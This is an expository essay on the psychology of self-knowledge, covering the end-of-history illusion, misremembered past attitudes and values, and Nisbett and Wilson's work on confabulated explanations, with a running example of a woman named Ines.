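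Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, studied 2,390 people who had answered in all three rounds and whose average age in the second was 55. Their average satisfaction hardly changed across the rounds, at 7.91, 7.98 and 7.94. In the second round, however, they described a steady climb, from a remembered 7.45 ten years earlier to an expected 8.20 ten years later.

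People under 60 tended to expect more improvement than they experienced, while older people tended to expect a decline that didn't come. Some of the older group's pessimism may have been more reasonable than it looks, because the people whose lives went worst in old age were probably the least likely to complete the final survey.

Harris and Busseri also looked at the amount of change regardless of direction. 38% of people had predicted it correctly, 36% had predicted too little and 26% too much. Since most people were either right or expected too much, they concluded that the illusion didn't describe most people's views of their life satisfaction.

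Quoidbach and colleagues replied that averages can hide what happens to individuals. The average height of all the lifts in a skyscraper barely changes, they pointed out, although each lift is constantly moving. They illustrated this with three imaginary people who expect to gain satisfaction on average but whose average stays the same, even though each of them changes by more than expected. These numbers would fit their example:

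| Person | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 |
| B | +1 | +2 |
| C | +1 | −4 |
| Average with signs | +1 | 0 |
| Average without signs | 1 | 2.67 |

Quoidbach and colleagues compared predicted and actual absolute change in satisfaction for 3,909 people in MIDUS. They found that satisfaction changed by about 0.15 points more than people had predicted. The gap was clear among people in their early forties to early seventies. People over 75 seemed to expect too much change, but there were few of them.

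Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, then ran the analysis both ways on their original 2,390 people.

| Change over about nine years | Predicted | Experienced | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.82 | 0.97 | Expected too little change |
| Directional | +0.22 | −0.04 | Expected too much improvement |

Both verdicts rest on correct calculations from the same people's answers. Busseri and Harris responded to the comparison with lifts that it also matters whether a lift is going up or down. Direction surely does matter to a person planning her life. But Quoidbach and colleagues had made a claim about the amount of change, and evidence that people expect too much improvement doesn't refute it.

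Among those who got the amount of change wrong, 58% had expected too little, a modest imbalance. They were a minority of all participants, but that doesn't mean much, because 38% got the amount exactly right, which makes it hard for either kind of mistake to reach a majority.

The bigger problem for Quoidbach and colleagues is that the gap is only 0.15 points and rests on a single question asked twice. If changes in satisfaction roughly follow a bell curve, random error with a standard deviation of less than half a point in each rating would be enough to produce the whole gap. People probably can't rate their entire lives more consistently than that. The best-guess objection also applies, since many people can't know whether their lives will go well over the next decade.

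The excess of predicted improvement has neither weakness. It also explains why the gap in the absolute figures disappeared among people in their thirties, even though the 2013 studies had found the largest gap for values among the young. People in their thirties expected large improvements, so they predicted a lot of change.

### Japan and the United States

If people underestimate future change because they like to think well of themselves, the illusion may be weaker in cultures that value personal growth less. *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) describes two studies in which Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura compared Japan with the United States.

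In the first, they used existing answers from about 5,000 middle-aged people, who had rated several parts of their lives at present, ten years earlier and ten years in the future. They subtracted the change each person predicted from the change they recalled. Both American and Japanese participants recalled more change than they predicted in their life satisfaction, family relationships and work, but the difference was larger among Americans. Americans also tended to rate their past lower than their present, whereas Japanese participants tended to rate it higher.

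In the second study, just over 1,600 people answered questions online about their personality, and the results were similar. Americans with higher self-esteem recalled more past change. People who felt they knew themselves well predicted less future change, and they were more common in the American sample.

These results fit the two motives Quoidbach and colleagues proposed, the wish to approve of oneself and to know oneself. People with higher self-esteem recalled more change, so part of the American pattern may come from disparaging the past rather than misjudging the future. Haas and Omura couldn't check this because, as Young notes, they didn't have people's actual scores over the twenty years.

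Another weakness of their method is that people whose lives or personalities really are settling down should recall more change than they predict. In an experiment in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but didn't expect either trait to change further. That looks like the end-of-history illusion, but it also resembles the usual course of development, in which openness rises until adolescence and then levels off. Some of these people may simply have known how personalities tend to develop.

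In *Accelerated Psychosocial Aging*, Hong (2017) compared 4,803 Americans with 974 Japanese adults and found similar differences between age groups in the two countries, with younger adults perceiving improvement in their lives. But Japanese adults began to expect lower satisfaction at an earlier age. Someone comparing the two countries' averages could mistake this difference in timing for a difference in how changeable people think they are.

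### Children, and beliefs about other people

*Forever young* (2024) describes two studies in which 256 children aged 4 to 11 accepted that they had changed in the past but tended not to expect to change in the future, even when the same child was asked about both. In a third study, with 83 children, the pattern disappeared when the questions were about other people.

This last result counts against the best-guess objection, since children who were only making best guesses should have predicted just as little change for others. It suggests that something about thinking of oneself leads children to predict less change. Still, four-year-olds have a lot to learn about growing up, and adults might show the same pattern for other reasons.

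Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 American adults how much people on average, not they themselves, change in 25 characteristics between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants thought the five broad personality traits changed less than almost all the other characteristics, including self-esteem, income and sleep.

The researchers then estimated real changes from eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. Average extraversion, for example, was 0.78 standard deviations lower at age 90 than at 15, but its total movement, counting every yearly rise and fall, was 1.29 standard deviations. Conscientiousness moved by 1.91 in total, more than life satisfaction, self-esteem or loneliness.

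The participants had underestimated the change in all five traits relative to the other characteristics. Because a rating such as "5 out of 11" can't be converted into standard deviations, Wright and colleagues could only compare how the characteristics ranked, or how far each was from the average.

Harris and Busseri suspected in 2019 that people may regard life satisfaction as more changeable than character, and Wright and colleagues' participants did. People may therefore predict large changes in their happiness and small ones in their personality partly because of general beliefs about which things change, and not only because they want to flatter themselves. Vanity may still contribute, since Wright and colleagues say that people generally expect others to change more than they will themselves. Their study didn't cover Schwartz's values, so it doesn't show whether people think of values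 as more like personality or more like happiness.

### How much adult values change

A forecast of "about the same" is poor only if values change much. The average shifts among Dutch adults are small. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year relative to people's other values, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015. If these rates held for ten years, the largest shift would be about 0.2 standard deviations. Conformity, benevolence and self-direction showed no clear average change, although benevolence and conformity tended to rise in younger adults and fall in older ones.

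Individuals' ratings changed far more than these averages suggest. Roughly half of the variation in the Dutch ratings was between answers the same person gave in different years. Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe this as value change, but it also includes inconsistent answers and passing moods. When they allowed each person a separate steady upward or downward trend, those trends explained only 1% to 2% of the variation. This is surprisingly little evidence of drift, but the survey may have missed some because people had answered only about three times on average, which makes it hard to tell a slow trend from a few uneven ratings.

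Studies of how well people keep their place relative to others show a similar mixture. Smallenbroek and Stanciu report an average correlation of 0.56 between value ratings made one to two years apart. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a two-year study of Australian adults by Bardi and colleagues in which the correlation ranged from 0.26 for power to 0.58 for self-direction. Some of that change is noise, since even ratings made six weeks apart correlate at about 0.75.

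As a rough correction, we can divide the average for one to two years, 0.56, by the six-week figure, which happens to give about 0.75 again. With this corrected figure, and if people's values roughly follow a bell curve, about 77% of those who now give a value above-average importance would still do so one to two years later, while about 23% would have dropped below the average.

How much people's values change also depends on their age. Smallenbroek and colleagues followed German peace activists for 18 years and a sample of the general population for 26, and found changes in all of the broader groups of values up to the age of 40. As people got older, self-transcendence and conservation values became more important to them and self-enhancement values less so. A three-year study in New Zealand, which Smallenbroek and Stanciu summarise, found that conservation values were least stable between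 the ages of 25 and 34 and most stable between 67 and 73.

When Ines made her forecast at thirty, she was therefore at an age when values still tend to change. She couldn't have known that achievement would fall by three points, but she could reasonably have expected it to become less important to her, and security and benevolence more important.

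## Remembering what one used to think

When people in a long-running survey fail to recall a change in their ratings, it's hard to tell whether they forgot a real change or their ratings just varied at random. Experiments can help because researchers can deliberately change some people's minds and compare them with people they didn't try to influence. Psychologists have done this since about 1970, mostly with opinions on public questions, which are easier than values to change in a few hours.

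### Opinions changed on purpose

Bem and McConnell (1970), in *Testing the self-perception explanation of dissonance phenomena*, had students write essays against a view they held. This tends to move people towards the position they are defending, and it did so here. When asked what they had thought before the essay, the students tended to report something close to their new opinion.

Bem believed that people often infer their own attitudes as an outsider would, from what they say and do. According to the rival theory, cognitive dissonance, the essay clashes with the writer's real opinion, and she changes the opinion to relieve the discomfort. If she no longer knows what her opinion was, it's hard to see what the essay could clash with. Greenwald (1975) explains that the two theories make opposite predictions about reminding people of their original view. Dissonance theory predicts that a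 reminder will produce more change by sharpening the clash, while Bem's theory predicts less change because people have less need to guess. The memory error doesn't depend on which theory is right, since someone could feel the clash, change her mind and only afterwards forget her old opinion.

In *The perception of consistency in attitudes*, Goethals and Reckman (1973) asked American high school pupils about a range of social issues, including whether to bus children to schools outside their neighbourhood to mix black and white pupils. *Our Secret Attitude Changes* recounts that the pupils returned a couple of weeks later to discuss busing in small groups. The members of each group agreed with one another, except for a student the researchers had planted to persuade them of the opposite view.

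The pupils moved towards the planted person's position. The researchers then asked them to recall their original answers and reminded them that their recall could be checked against the questionnaires. Pupils who had opposed busing remembered being much more favourable to it than they had been, while those who had supported it remembered being, on average, slightly against. A control group that hadn't taken part in the discussions recalled its answers accurately, so the errors came from the change of mind rather than the two-week delay.

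### A text about spanking

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, ran a more careful version with beliefs about a factual question, whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. They chose students who were fairly sure either way, with ratings of 1 to 3 or 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale. Six to eleven weeks later, each student read a text of nearly 2,000 words presenting one randomly chosen side of the research. The students then rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and were given another and asked to circle the number they had chosen at the start of the semester.

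In the table, 1 is the strongest form of the student's initial belief, 5 is "unsure" and 9 is the strongest form of the opposite belief. The first experiment had 128 students and the second had 117.

| Experiment and text | First rating | Rating after reading | Recollection of first rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, text agreed with the student | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| First, text disagreed | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
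| Second, text agreed with the student | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |
| Second, text disagreed | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |

Students who read a text they disagreed with changed their views by 1.79 points in the first experiment and 1.74 in the second. In both, they remembered a change of only 0.44 points, about a quarter of the actual amount.

That figure exaggerates the failure of memory a little. Someone who first answered 1 can only misremember in one direction, and because the researchers picked people near the ends of the scale, some drift towards the middle would have happened anyway. The students who read a text they agreed with give a rough measure of these effects. Their recollections were off by 0.42 points in both experiments, against 1.35 and 1.30 points for the others. The opposing text therefore added about 0.9 points of memory error. It also added about 1.4 points of belief change, so the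 students' memories of their earlier beliefs shifted by roughly two thirds as much as the beliefs themselves.

Wolfe and Williams then used a statistical model to argue that the text distorted memory only by changing belief. This is plausible, but the model overstates the link because they calculated both belief change and memory error as differences from the same first rating. A student who circled 2 in September when she meant 3 would get an extra point on both. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups doesn't have this problem.

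How well students had understood or remembered the text made no detectable difference. Perhaps this is to be expected, since knowing the text helps a student explain what she thinks now but doesn't help her recall what she thought in September.

### Political opinions over months and years

Experiments like these produce a sudden change of opinion on a subject the participants may never have cared much about. *Stability and change in political attitudes* (Markus, 1986) examined ordinary change over nine years. It used surveys in which American parents and their children gave their views on political issues in 1973. In 1982 they gave their views again and tried to recall their earlier answers. Their recollections were closer to their 1982 views than to their 1973 answers.

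Researchers who surveyed American adults during the 2016 presidential election found much the same over less than six months. In May, while the parties were still choosing their nominees, people rated four candidates from 0 to 100. Shortly before the November vote, 414 of them rated the candidates again and tried to recall their May ratings. Their November ratings predicted these recollections more strongly (standardised weight 0.58) than their actual May ratings did (0.37). Among Democrats who had preferred someone other than Hillary Clinton, her average rating rose from 42 to 51, but they remembered their earlier rating as 47 on average.

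Noise accounts for some of this, since people gave their recollections and their November ratings in a single sitting. But the Clinton figures, which are averages over 182 people, also show recollections shifted towards people's current views.

Some people may also fail to recall an earlier opinion because they never really had one. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) describe the political scientist Philip Converse's finding that some people's answers to policy questions varied almost randomly over time. He called these "non-attitudes". Someone who made up an opinion on busing because a researcher asked for one has little reason to remember it nine years later. Wolfe and Williams grant that some of their students may have formed a belief about spanking on the spot. This possibility weakens the case for a blind spot about values, since most people have thought about honesty or security before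 a psychologist asks about them.

### Ross's account: working backwards from the present

In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross proposed an explanation that covers most of these results. He suggested that people asked about an earlier attitude take three steps:

1. They consider what they think now, which comes to mind easily.
2. They apply an "implicit theory", an everyday belief they may never have put into words, about whether this kind of thing stays the same or changes.
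3. They adjust their present view accordingly and report the result as a memory.

Most people assume that their opinions are fairly stable. Someone who assumes this makes little or no adjustment at the third step, so if she has changed her mind, she will "remember" having always held her new view.

Ross also applied the idea to behaviour, in an experiment that the Association for Psychological Science's *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science* uses as an illustration. He and his colleagues told some university students that frequent brushing was good for their teeth and others that it could do harm. The first group recalled brushing more often in the previous weeks than the second. The two groups had presumably brushed equally often, so they seem to have inferred their past behaviour from an attitude they had only just acquired.

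Let *P* be a person's past rating, *C* her current one and *T* the change she believes has taken place. If she relied on inference alone, she would recall her past rating as *C* − *T*. Her error would then be (*C* − *T*) − *P*, which equals the actual change, *C* − *P*, minus the change she believes has taken place, *T*.

| Past rating | Current rating | Believed change | Recalled past rating | Error |
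|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 6 | 3 | −2 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 6 | +2 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | +2 | 3 | −2 |

In the second row, on achievement, Ines knows she has become less ambitious but underestimates by how much. The person in the third row describes her past exactly right without remembering it, because her theory happens to be true. This is a reason to be careful with the 2013 finding that people recalled about as much personality change as others had actually gone through. They may just have had a sensible idea of how much people change in ten years.

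People don't rely on inference alone. The voters' May ratings still had some influence on what they recalled in November, so they must have remembered something or had some other clue.

### Remembering a change that didn't happen

In the last row of the table, the person hasn't changed but believes she has improved, so she remembers being worse than she was. Ross's account predicts this error, provided the person has a reason to expect change, but an account in which people only remember their past as more like their present would not.

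In *Getting what you want by revising what you had*, Conway and Ross (1984) studied students who wanted to take a study-skills course. The students first rated their study skills, and then some took the course while others were put on a waiting list. Some weeks later, all of them tried to recall their original ratings. Those who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they actually had, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course did not improve students' grades, but those who had taken it later remembered their grades as better than they were. They had expected to improve but had improved little, so they created a sense of improvement by lowering their opinion of their past skills.

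Wilson and Ross (2001), in *From chump to champ*, think people have a more general motive for criticizing their past selves. Most people like to think well of themselves, but if they keep raising their opinion of their present selves, a bad mark or a colleague's criticism will eventually contradict it. Criticizing a past self is a safer way to feel good about the present one. In the first two studies, people were more critical of their distant past selves than of their present selves. In the third, they were again more critical of their past selves, even though ratings made at the time showed no improvement.

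In one experiment, students rated themselves on twelve characteristics, as they were now and as they had been two months earlier. The instructions made the two months seem long to some students ("Think all the way back to the beginning of this term") and short to others. Only the first group thought they had improved. Students saw little change when they rated an acquaintance, which suggests that the effect isn't just a general belief that students mature quickly.

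A small attempt to repeat this failed. In *Change Over Time*, a student paper from Gustavus Adolphus College in Minnesota, Lawson gave 80 students the same kind of task over three and a half months. Overall, they rated their past and present selves about equally, and making the past seem distant didn't lower their ratings of their past selves. There was some sign that they rated their past selves lower on positive traits alone. On those traits, they gave their present selves 6.80 out of 10, their "distant" past selves 6.75 and their "recent" past selves 6.52, but Wilson and Ross's account predicts that the distant selves would score lower than the recent ones. A study of 80 students at one college can't refute a series of studies, but the instruction about distance may be weak or unreliable.

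Asking people how they have changed could also make their past selves look worse, even if vanity plays no part. Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach (2024), in *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals*, base this explanation on the observation that good qualities are common and rather alike, while bad ones are rarer and more varied. When Ines looks for what she has in common with her thirty-year-old self, she will mostly find good things, such as being kind and reliable. When she looks for differences, she is more likely to find something bad.

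People can also think their opinions have hardened when they haven't. Wolfe and Williams point to studies in which participants read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue. Participants often reported afterward that their attitudes had become more extreme, but ratings taken before and after reading mostly showed no such change.

The results of Molouki and colleagues for values fit neither tendency neatly, since their students recalled too much improvement and their graduates didn't.

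### Whether the theory explains too much

An account that allows errors in both directions risks explaining any result. We can say that people assumed stability when they recall too little change, and that they expected to change when they recall too much. *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection*, a study of how Romanians remember their political and economic past, makes the related criticism that Ross accepted that people apply these theories only under certain conditions but didn't explore what those conditions are.

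The remedy is to measure what people believe about change before testing their memory, or better still to alter that belief. Conway and Ross came close, since people given a place on a course have good reason to expect improvement. In later experiments, people were more critical of past selves that felt distant, but only if they believed that character can change. The researchers found the same pattern when they instilled the belief themselves. This is good evidence that beliefs about change affect how people see their past, at least for personal qualities.

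For opinions the case is less settled. Wolfe and Williams point out that their students may not have applied any theory. A text they had just read would have been fresh in their minds, and the belief that went with it may simply have come to mind first when they tried to remember September. Such "fluency" explains why people drag the past towards the present. It does not explain the study-skills course, where students pushed the past away. Both processes could be at work, and the spanking experiments weren't built to separate them. (Asking for the recollection before the current belief would at least stop people copying the number they had just written. Wolfe and Williams tried this in later work, and it made no difference.)

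Studies of the pandemic show that people misremembered their earlier views of it in opposite directions. *Learning from the past* describes a German survey that asked people about the risk of COVID-19 and their trust in science in 2020, then asked them at the end of 2022 to recall their answers. Vaccinated people tended to overestimate how worried and trusting they had been, while unvaccinated people tended to underestimate it. The distortion was greatest among those who considered their vaccination status an important part of their identity. Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023), in *Historical Narratives about the COVID-19 Pandemic are Motivationally Biased*, combined this survey with three other studies, covering 10,776 people in 11 countries, and found throughout that recollections depended strongly on people's current evaluations. This is the best recent evidence for the general pattern,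 and it suggests that Ross's account needs to include a motive. A belief that opinions are stable would pull both groups' recollections towards their present views, but it doesn't explain why identity should make the pull stronger.

### What people remember well

The 2016 voters were bad at recalling how much they had liked each candidate, but good at recalling whom they had supported. Among Democrats, 90% of those who had backed Clinton in May said so in November, and 91% of those who had preferred someone else remembered that. They weren't noticeably more likely to misremember in favour of the eventual nominee than against her. A choice between named people is easier to remember than a position on a scale, especially for someone who argued about it with friends at the time.

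People may also remember the direction of a change after forgetting its size. *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, a study of people working from home, found that their recollections of earlier levels drifted towards present levels, but they still reliably remembered whether things had got better or worse. Ines similarly misremembers where she started on achievement, security and benevolence, but correctly remembers which way she moved on each.

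Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, suggests a possible explanation for the difference. An earlier attitude can influence later judgements only if the person can still recall it or the information it was based on. Someone who marched against busing can use the memory of the march to recall their attitude, which someone who only ticked a box can't do. It isn't obvious how this applies to values. Ines can recall many things she did for her career at thirty, and could use them to correct her guess. But if her values changed gradually, she has no moment of changing her mind to recall, and she may reinterpret her old actions, deciding that she worked those weekends because she was afraid of her boss.

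### Forgetting, or wanting to look consistent

Some of these people may have remembered their earlier views accurately but not wanted to admit that a stranger had changed their minds in half an hour. Few people enjoy looking fickle, and in most of these studies the participants had just told the researcher their current views.

Goethals and Reckman reminded their pupils that they had their questionnaires, which makes deliberate lying less likely. A pupil who lied after that would risk looking both fickle and dishonest. In the 2016 study, people who said they valued consistency showed no more bias than others, though the researchers used only three questions to measure how much people valued it. People who were more confident in their memory relied slightly more on their current views, which would be odd if they were knowingly hiding a change of mind. When the researchers explained the bias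 to participants and asked whether it might have affected their answers, only 24% said it might.

Paying people for accuracy tests more directly whether they remember their earlier views but misreport them. Sprengholz and colleagues found that neither warnings about common errors of recall nor small payments for accuracy reduced the bias. Large payments reduced it, but much of the error remained. The reduction could mean that some people had been misreporting what they remembered, or that they hadn't tried very hard to remember until they were offered enough money.

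## Explaining one's own choices without knowing their causes

After the discussion of busing, most of Goethals and Reckman's pupils said it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported the view they already held. None said it had changed their mind. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) use these pupils as one example of a general problem. They argue that people readily explain why they like someone or took a job, but have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind such judgements. Instead, people work out a plausible explanation, which feels like something they have observed in themselves.

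### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known example came about partly by accident. Nisbett and Wilson were running what looked like a consumer survey and had tried, without success, to influence people's choices through the smell of the clothes. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings, asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality, and then asked why. People tended to prefer pairs further to the right, and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost.

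*Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* gives the percentages of people who chose each item, from left to right, as 12, 17, 31 and 40. With 52 people, that is about 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only slightly more than 1% of the time.

Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance. The knit or the sheerness may have seemed a better reason for preferring one pair of stockings, but the pairs were identical, so neither can explain the choice.

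Most of the denials could have been correct, though. If position had had no influence, about 13 people would have chosen each pair. Position need only have moved 11 people from the two pairs on the left to the two on the right to produce the actual figures. The other 41 could have been correct that it made no difference to them. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that some people may have suspected the truth but not wanted to look silly. People don't always favour the right, either. One later attempt to repeat the result had mixed success, and in several similar studies people preferred items in the middle.

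The cause was clearer in another experiment, in which Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Some of these explanations were probably true, since about half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it without the word pairs.

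People can also get cause and effect backwards. Students who watched an interview with a cold, intolerant teacher said that his accent, appearance and mannerisms had made them like him less. But students who saw the same man behave warmly mostly found those features attractive, so the first group disliked the features because he was cold.

### Why outsiders give the same explanations

If people could observe the causes of their own judgements, they should explain them better than someone who wasn't there. Nisbett and Wilson report no such comparison for the stockings, but they do for several other experiments. In the most detailed, which Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details:

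- whether the file described her as attractive
- whether it said she had superb academic credentials
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the reader expected to meet her

The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and said how each detail had affected each judgement. Observers who never saw the file answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her. The researchers calculated the real effect of each detail by comparing readers whose files included it with readers whose files didn't.

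| Judgement | Correlation between readers' and observers' explanations | Correlation between readers' explanations and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers explained their judgements of intelligence very accurately, but so did the observers, presumably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. For the other three judgements, the readers' explanations bore little relation to the real effects, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Those shared mistakes are the most telling result, because they suggest that both groups relied on the same common beliefs about what influences such judgements.

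Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their own choices by drawing on general theories about why people do things. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may simply have asked himself why anyone enjoys parties. They suggest he needs to consult his private information only to check whether his worst enemies were there. People learn some of these theories as explicit rules and absorb others from their culture or their own experience. Most of the theories may well be true in general, but people go wrong by applying them to the wrong case.

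A correct explanation is therefore no proof of self-knowledge. If a stranger hits someone and walks away, the victim knows why he dislikes the stranger, but so does anyone who saw it happen. Nisbett and Wilson propose that people count as aware of an influence only if they report it more accurately than an observer who has a general description of the situation. (Researchers have since tried a comparable test on language models.)

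The experiment with the job application has two weaknesses. Each correlation rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each detail, so a figure such as 0.11 can't establish that people are generally ignorant of what influences them. Averages can also hide what individual readers know about themselves. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and every reader knew which way it had affected her. The average effect and the average reported effect would both be zero. Observers who guessed that the coffee made no difference would match the readers' average report exactly, even though each reader knew how the coffee had affected her and the observers didn't.

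### The chicken and the shovel

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. After the operation, a picture in the left half of the patient's field of vision reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand but usually can't produce speech. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes an experiment with one such patient in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998).

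Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a bird's foot to the patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to pick related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken, which went with the foot, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, which went with the snow. When they asked why he had chosen the shovel, he had to answer with his left hemisphere, which had received no information about the snow. Rather than say he didn't know, he immediately replied that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. According to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, he began his answer with "Oh, that's simple."

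*A little history goes a long way* describes a patient who got to his feet after researchers showed the words "stand up" to his right hemisphere. When they asked why, he said he needed to stretch.

Gazzaniga calls the capacity to produce such stories "the interpreter". He places it in the left hemisphere and thinks it operates in everyone. The split-brain experiments are better evidence of confabulation than the stocking study, because the researchers knew exactly why the left hand had chosen the shovel and why the patient couldn't say. But the surgery had kept him from knowing. Someone with an intact brain could have said "snow", because the information would have reached the left hemisphere too. The experiment proves that a person can sincerely give a false explanation without noticing that he is guessing, but it doesn't show how often people with intact brains do this.

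Gazzaniga's evidence from healthy people is less direct. In one task, people guess whether a light will appear at the top or bottom of a screen. It appears at the top 80% of the time, in random order, so someone who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time. People look for a pattern instead and are right only 68% of the time, the score they would get by guessing "top" at random 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). The right hemisphere of split-brain patients does better by sticking to "top". These results suggest that people look too hard for order in the world, which isn't quite the same as inventing reasons for their own choices. Gazzaniga warns that generalising even from one person to another can be dangerous, because the first three split-brain patients turned out to have right hemispheres that were unusually good at language.

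### Moral reasons that come after the judgement

Post-hoc rationalization means coming up with reasons for a judgement after reaching it in some other way. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that much moral reasoning works this way. In his view, people usually feel at once that an act is wrong and then look for reasons, often to persuade someone else.

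In Jonathan Haidt's best-known example of moral dumbfounding, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. People who condemn them often mention birth defects or emotional damage. When an interviewer points out that the story rules these out, many still insist that it was wrong but can't say why. Some of them may not have believed that nobody would get hurt, so harm could have been their real reason.

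Haidt thought that reasons can matter, since other people's arguments can change a person's intuitions. But if he is broadly right, someone's moral judgements could change while the reasons she gives stay the same. She may go on talking about fairness and harm because the people around her accept those reasons.

### Knowing what one thinks without knowing why

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, object that no evidence could refute Nisbett and Wilson's view as stated. If people explain themselves wrongly, the error counts as support for the theory, and if they explain themselves correctly, they are said to have applied a correct general rule. Smith and Miller also object that Nisbett and Wilson define causes so that people cannot observe them. In the job application experiment, the effect of the coffee was a difference between groups of readers, but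 each reader saw only one version of the file. When Smith and Miller reanalysed that experiment, they found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes. They recommended asking when people have such access rather than whether they have it.

Evidence that people explain themselves better than observers do could refute the theory, so the charge that nothing could is too strong. But Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), call that comparison confounded and think that many of the results may reflect "demand characteristics", hints in an experiment about what the researchers expect. One likely example is a study by Nisbett and Wilson in which students rated a film while someone ran a power saw outside. Just after the experimenter apologised for the poor viewing conditions, 55% of them said that the noise had lowered at least one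 of their ratings, although it had no detectable effect.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accept that people in these experiments did no better than observers, but attribute this to the questions they were asked. They argue that people can report what they were paying attention to, as long as it is still in short-term memory. If a researcher asks about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon therefore favour having people think aloud as they work. A shopper who says "This pair feels smoother" while choosing could be reporting her impression accurately, even if she has no idea that the position of the stockings produced it.

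Nisbett and Wilson accept a similar distinction. They agree that people know more than observers about their own sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans, and deny only that people can observe how these came about. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't make the shopper right to think she chose the stockings for their quality.

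A recent series of experiments is harder to reconcile with Nisbett and Wilson's view. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to make many choices between rental homes, or between films, described by nine attributes, and then to report how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes.

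The researchers also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to estimate the weights accurately. The observers did worse, with correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. By Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, the choosers were aware of something that observers couldn't see. The choosers were not as good at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

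The task did make accurate reports easier, because participants had the attributes in a table in front of them and the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. Participants may also have drawn on general knowledge about themselves, such as a lifelong dislike of small rooms. Morris and colleagues can't rule out that this explains the whole advantage, but they think it unlikely because people with more experience of such choices weren't more accurate.

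In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) compares people's ignorance of their own mental processes to a famous experiment's finding that viewers busy with another task often fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. He suggests that people could learn to notice some of these processes by attending to them. If so, the failure Nisbett and Wilson found is common but not always permanent. Morris says the evidence so far is mostly indirect, and much of it comes from therapy and meditation.

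### How a good explanation can hide a change in values

Suppose that Ines received the same job offer in 2015 and 2025. The new job scores 9 out of 10 for achievement but 3 for benevolence, because its long hours would leave her little time for her family. Her current job scores 4 for achievement and 7 for benevolence. For each job, she multiplies each score by the importance she gives that value and adds up the results. Morris and colleagues call this the "classically rational" model of such choices.

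| Year | Importance of achievement | Importance of benevolence | Total for new job | Total for current job | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6 | 4 | 66 | 52 | Accept |
| 2025 | 3 | 6 | 45 | 54 | Decline |

If someone asks Ines in 2025 why she declined the job, she may say that the hours were too long. That was a real reason, and one any observer might have guessed. But the hours were just as long in 2015, when she would have accepted. Her explanation leaves out that the hours now matter more to her, compared with success, than they did then. If she explains all her choices by describing the options, she may never have to consider whether she has changed. Nisbett and Wilson give some reason to expect explanations of this kind, since they think a question about an object tends to focus people's attention on the object's properties.

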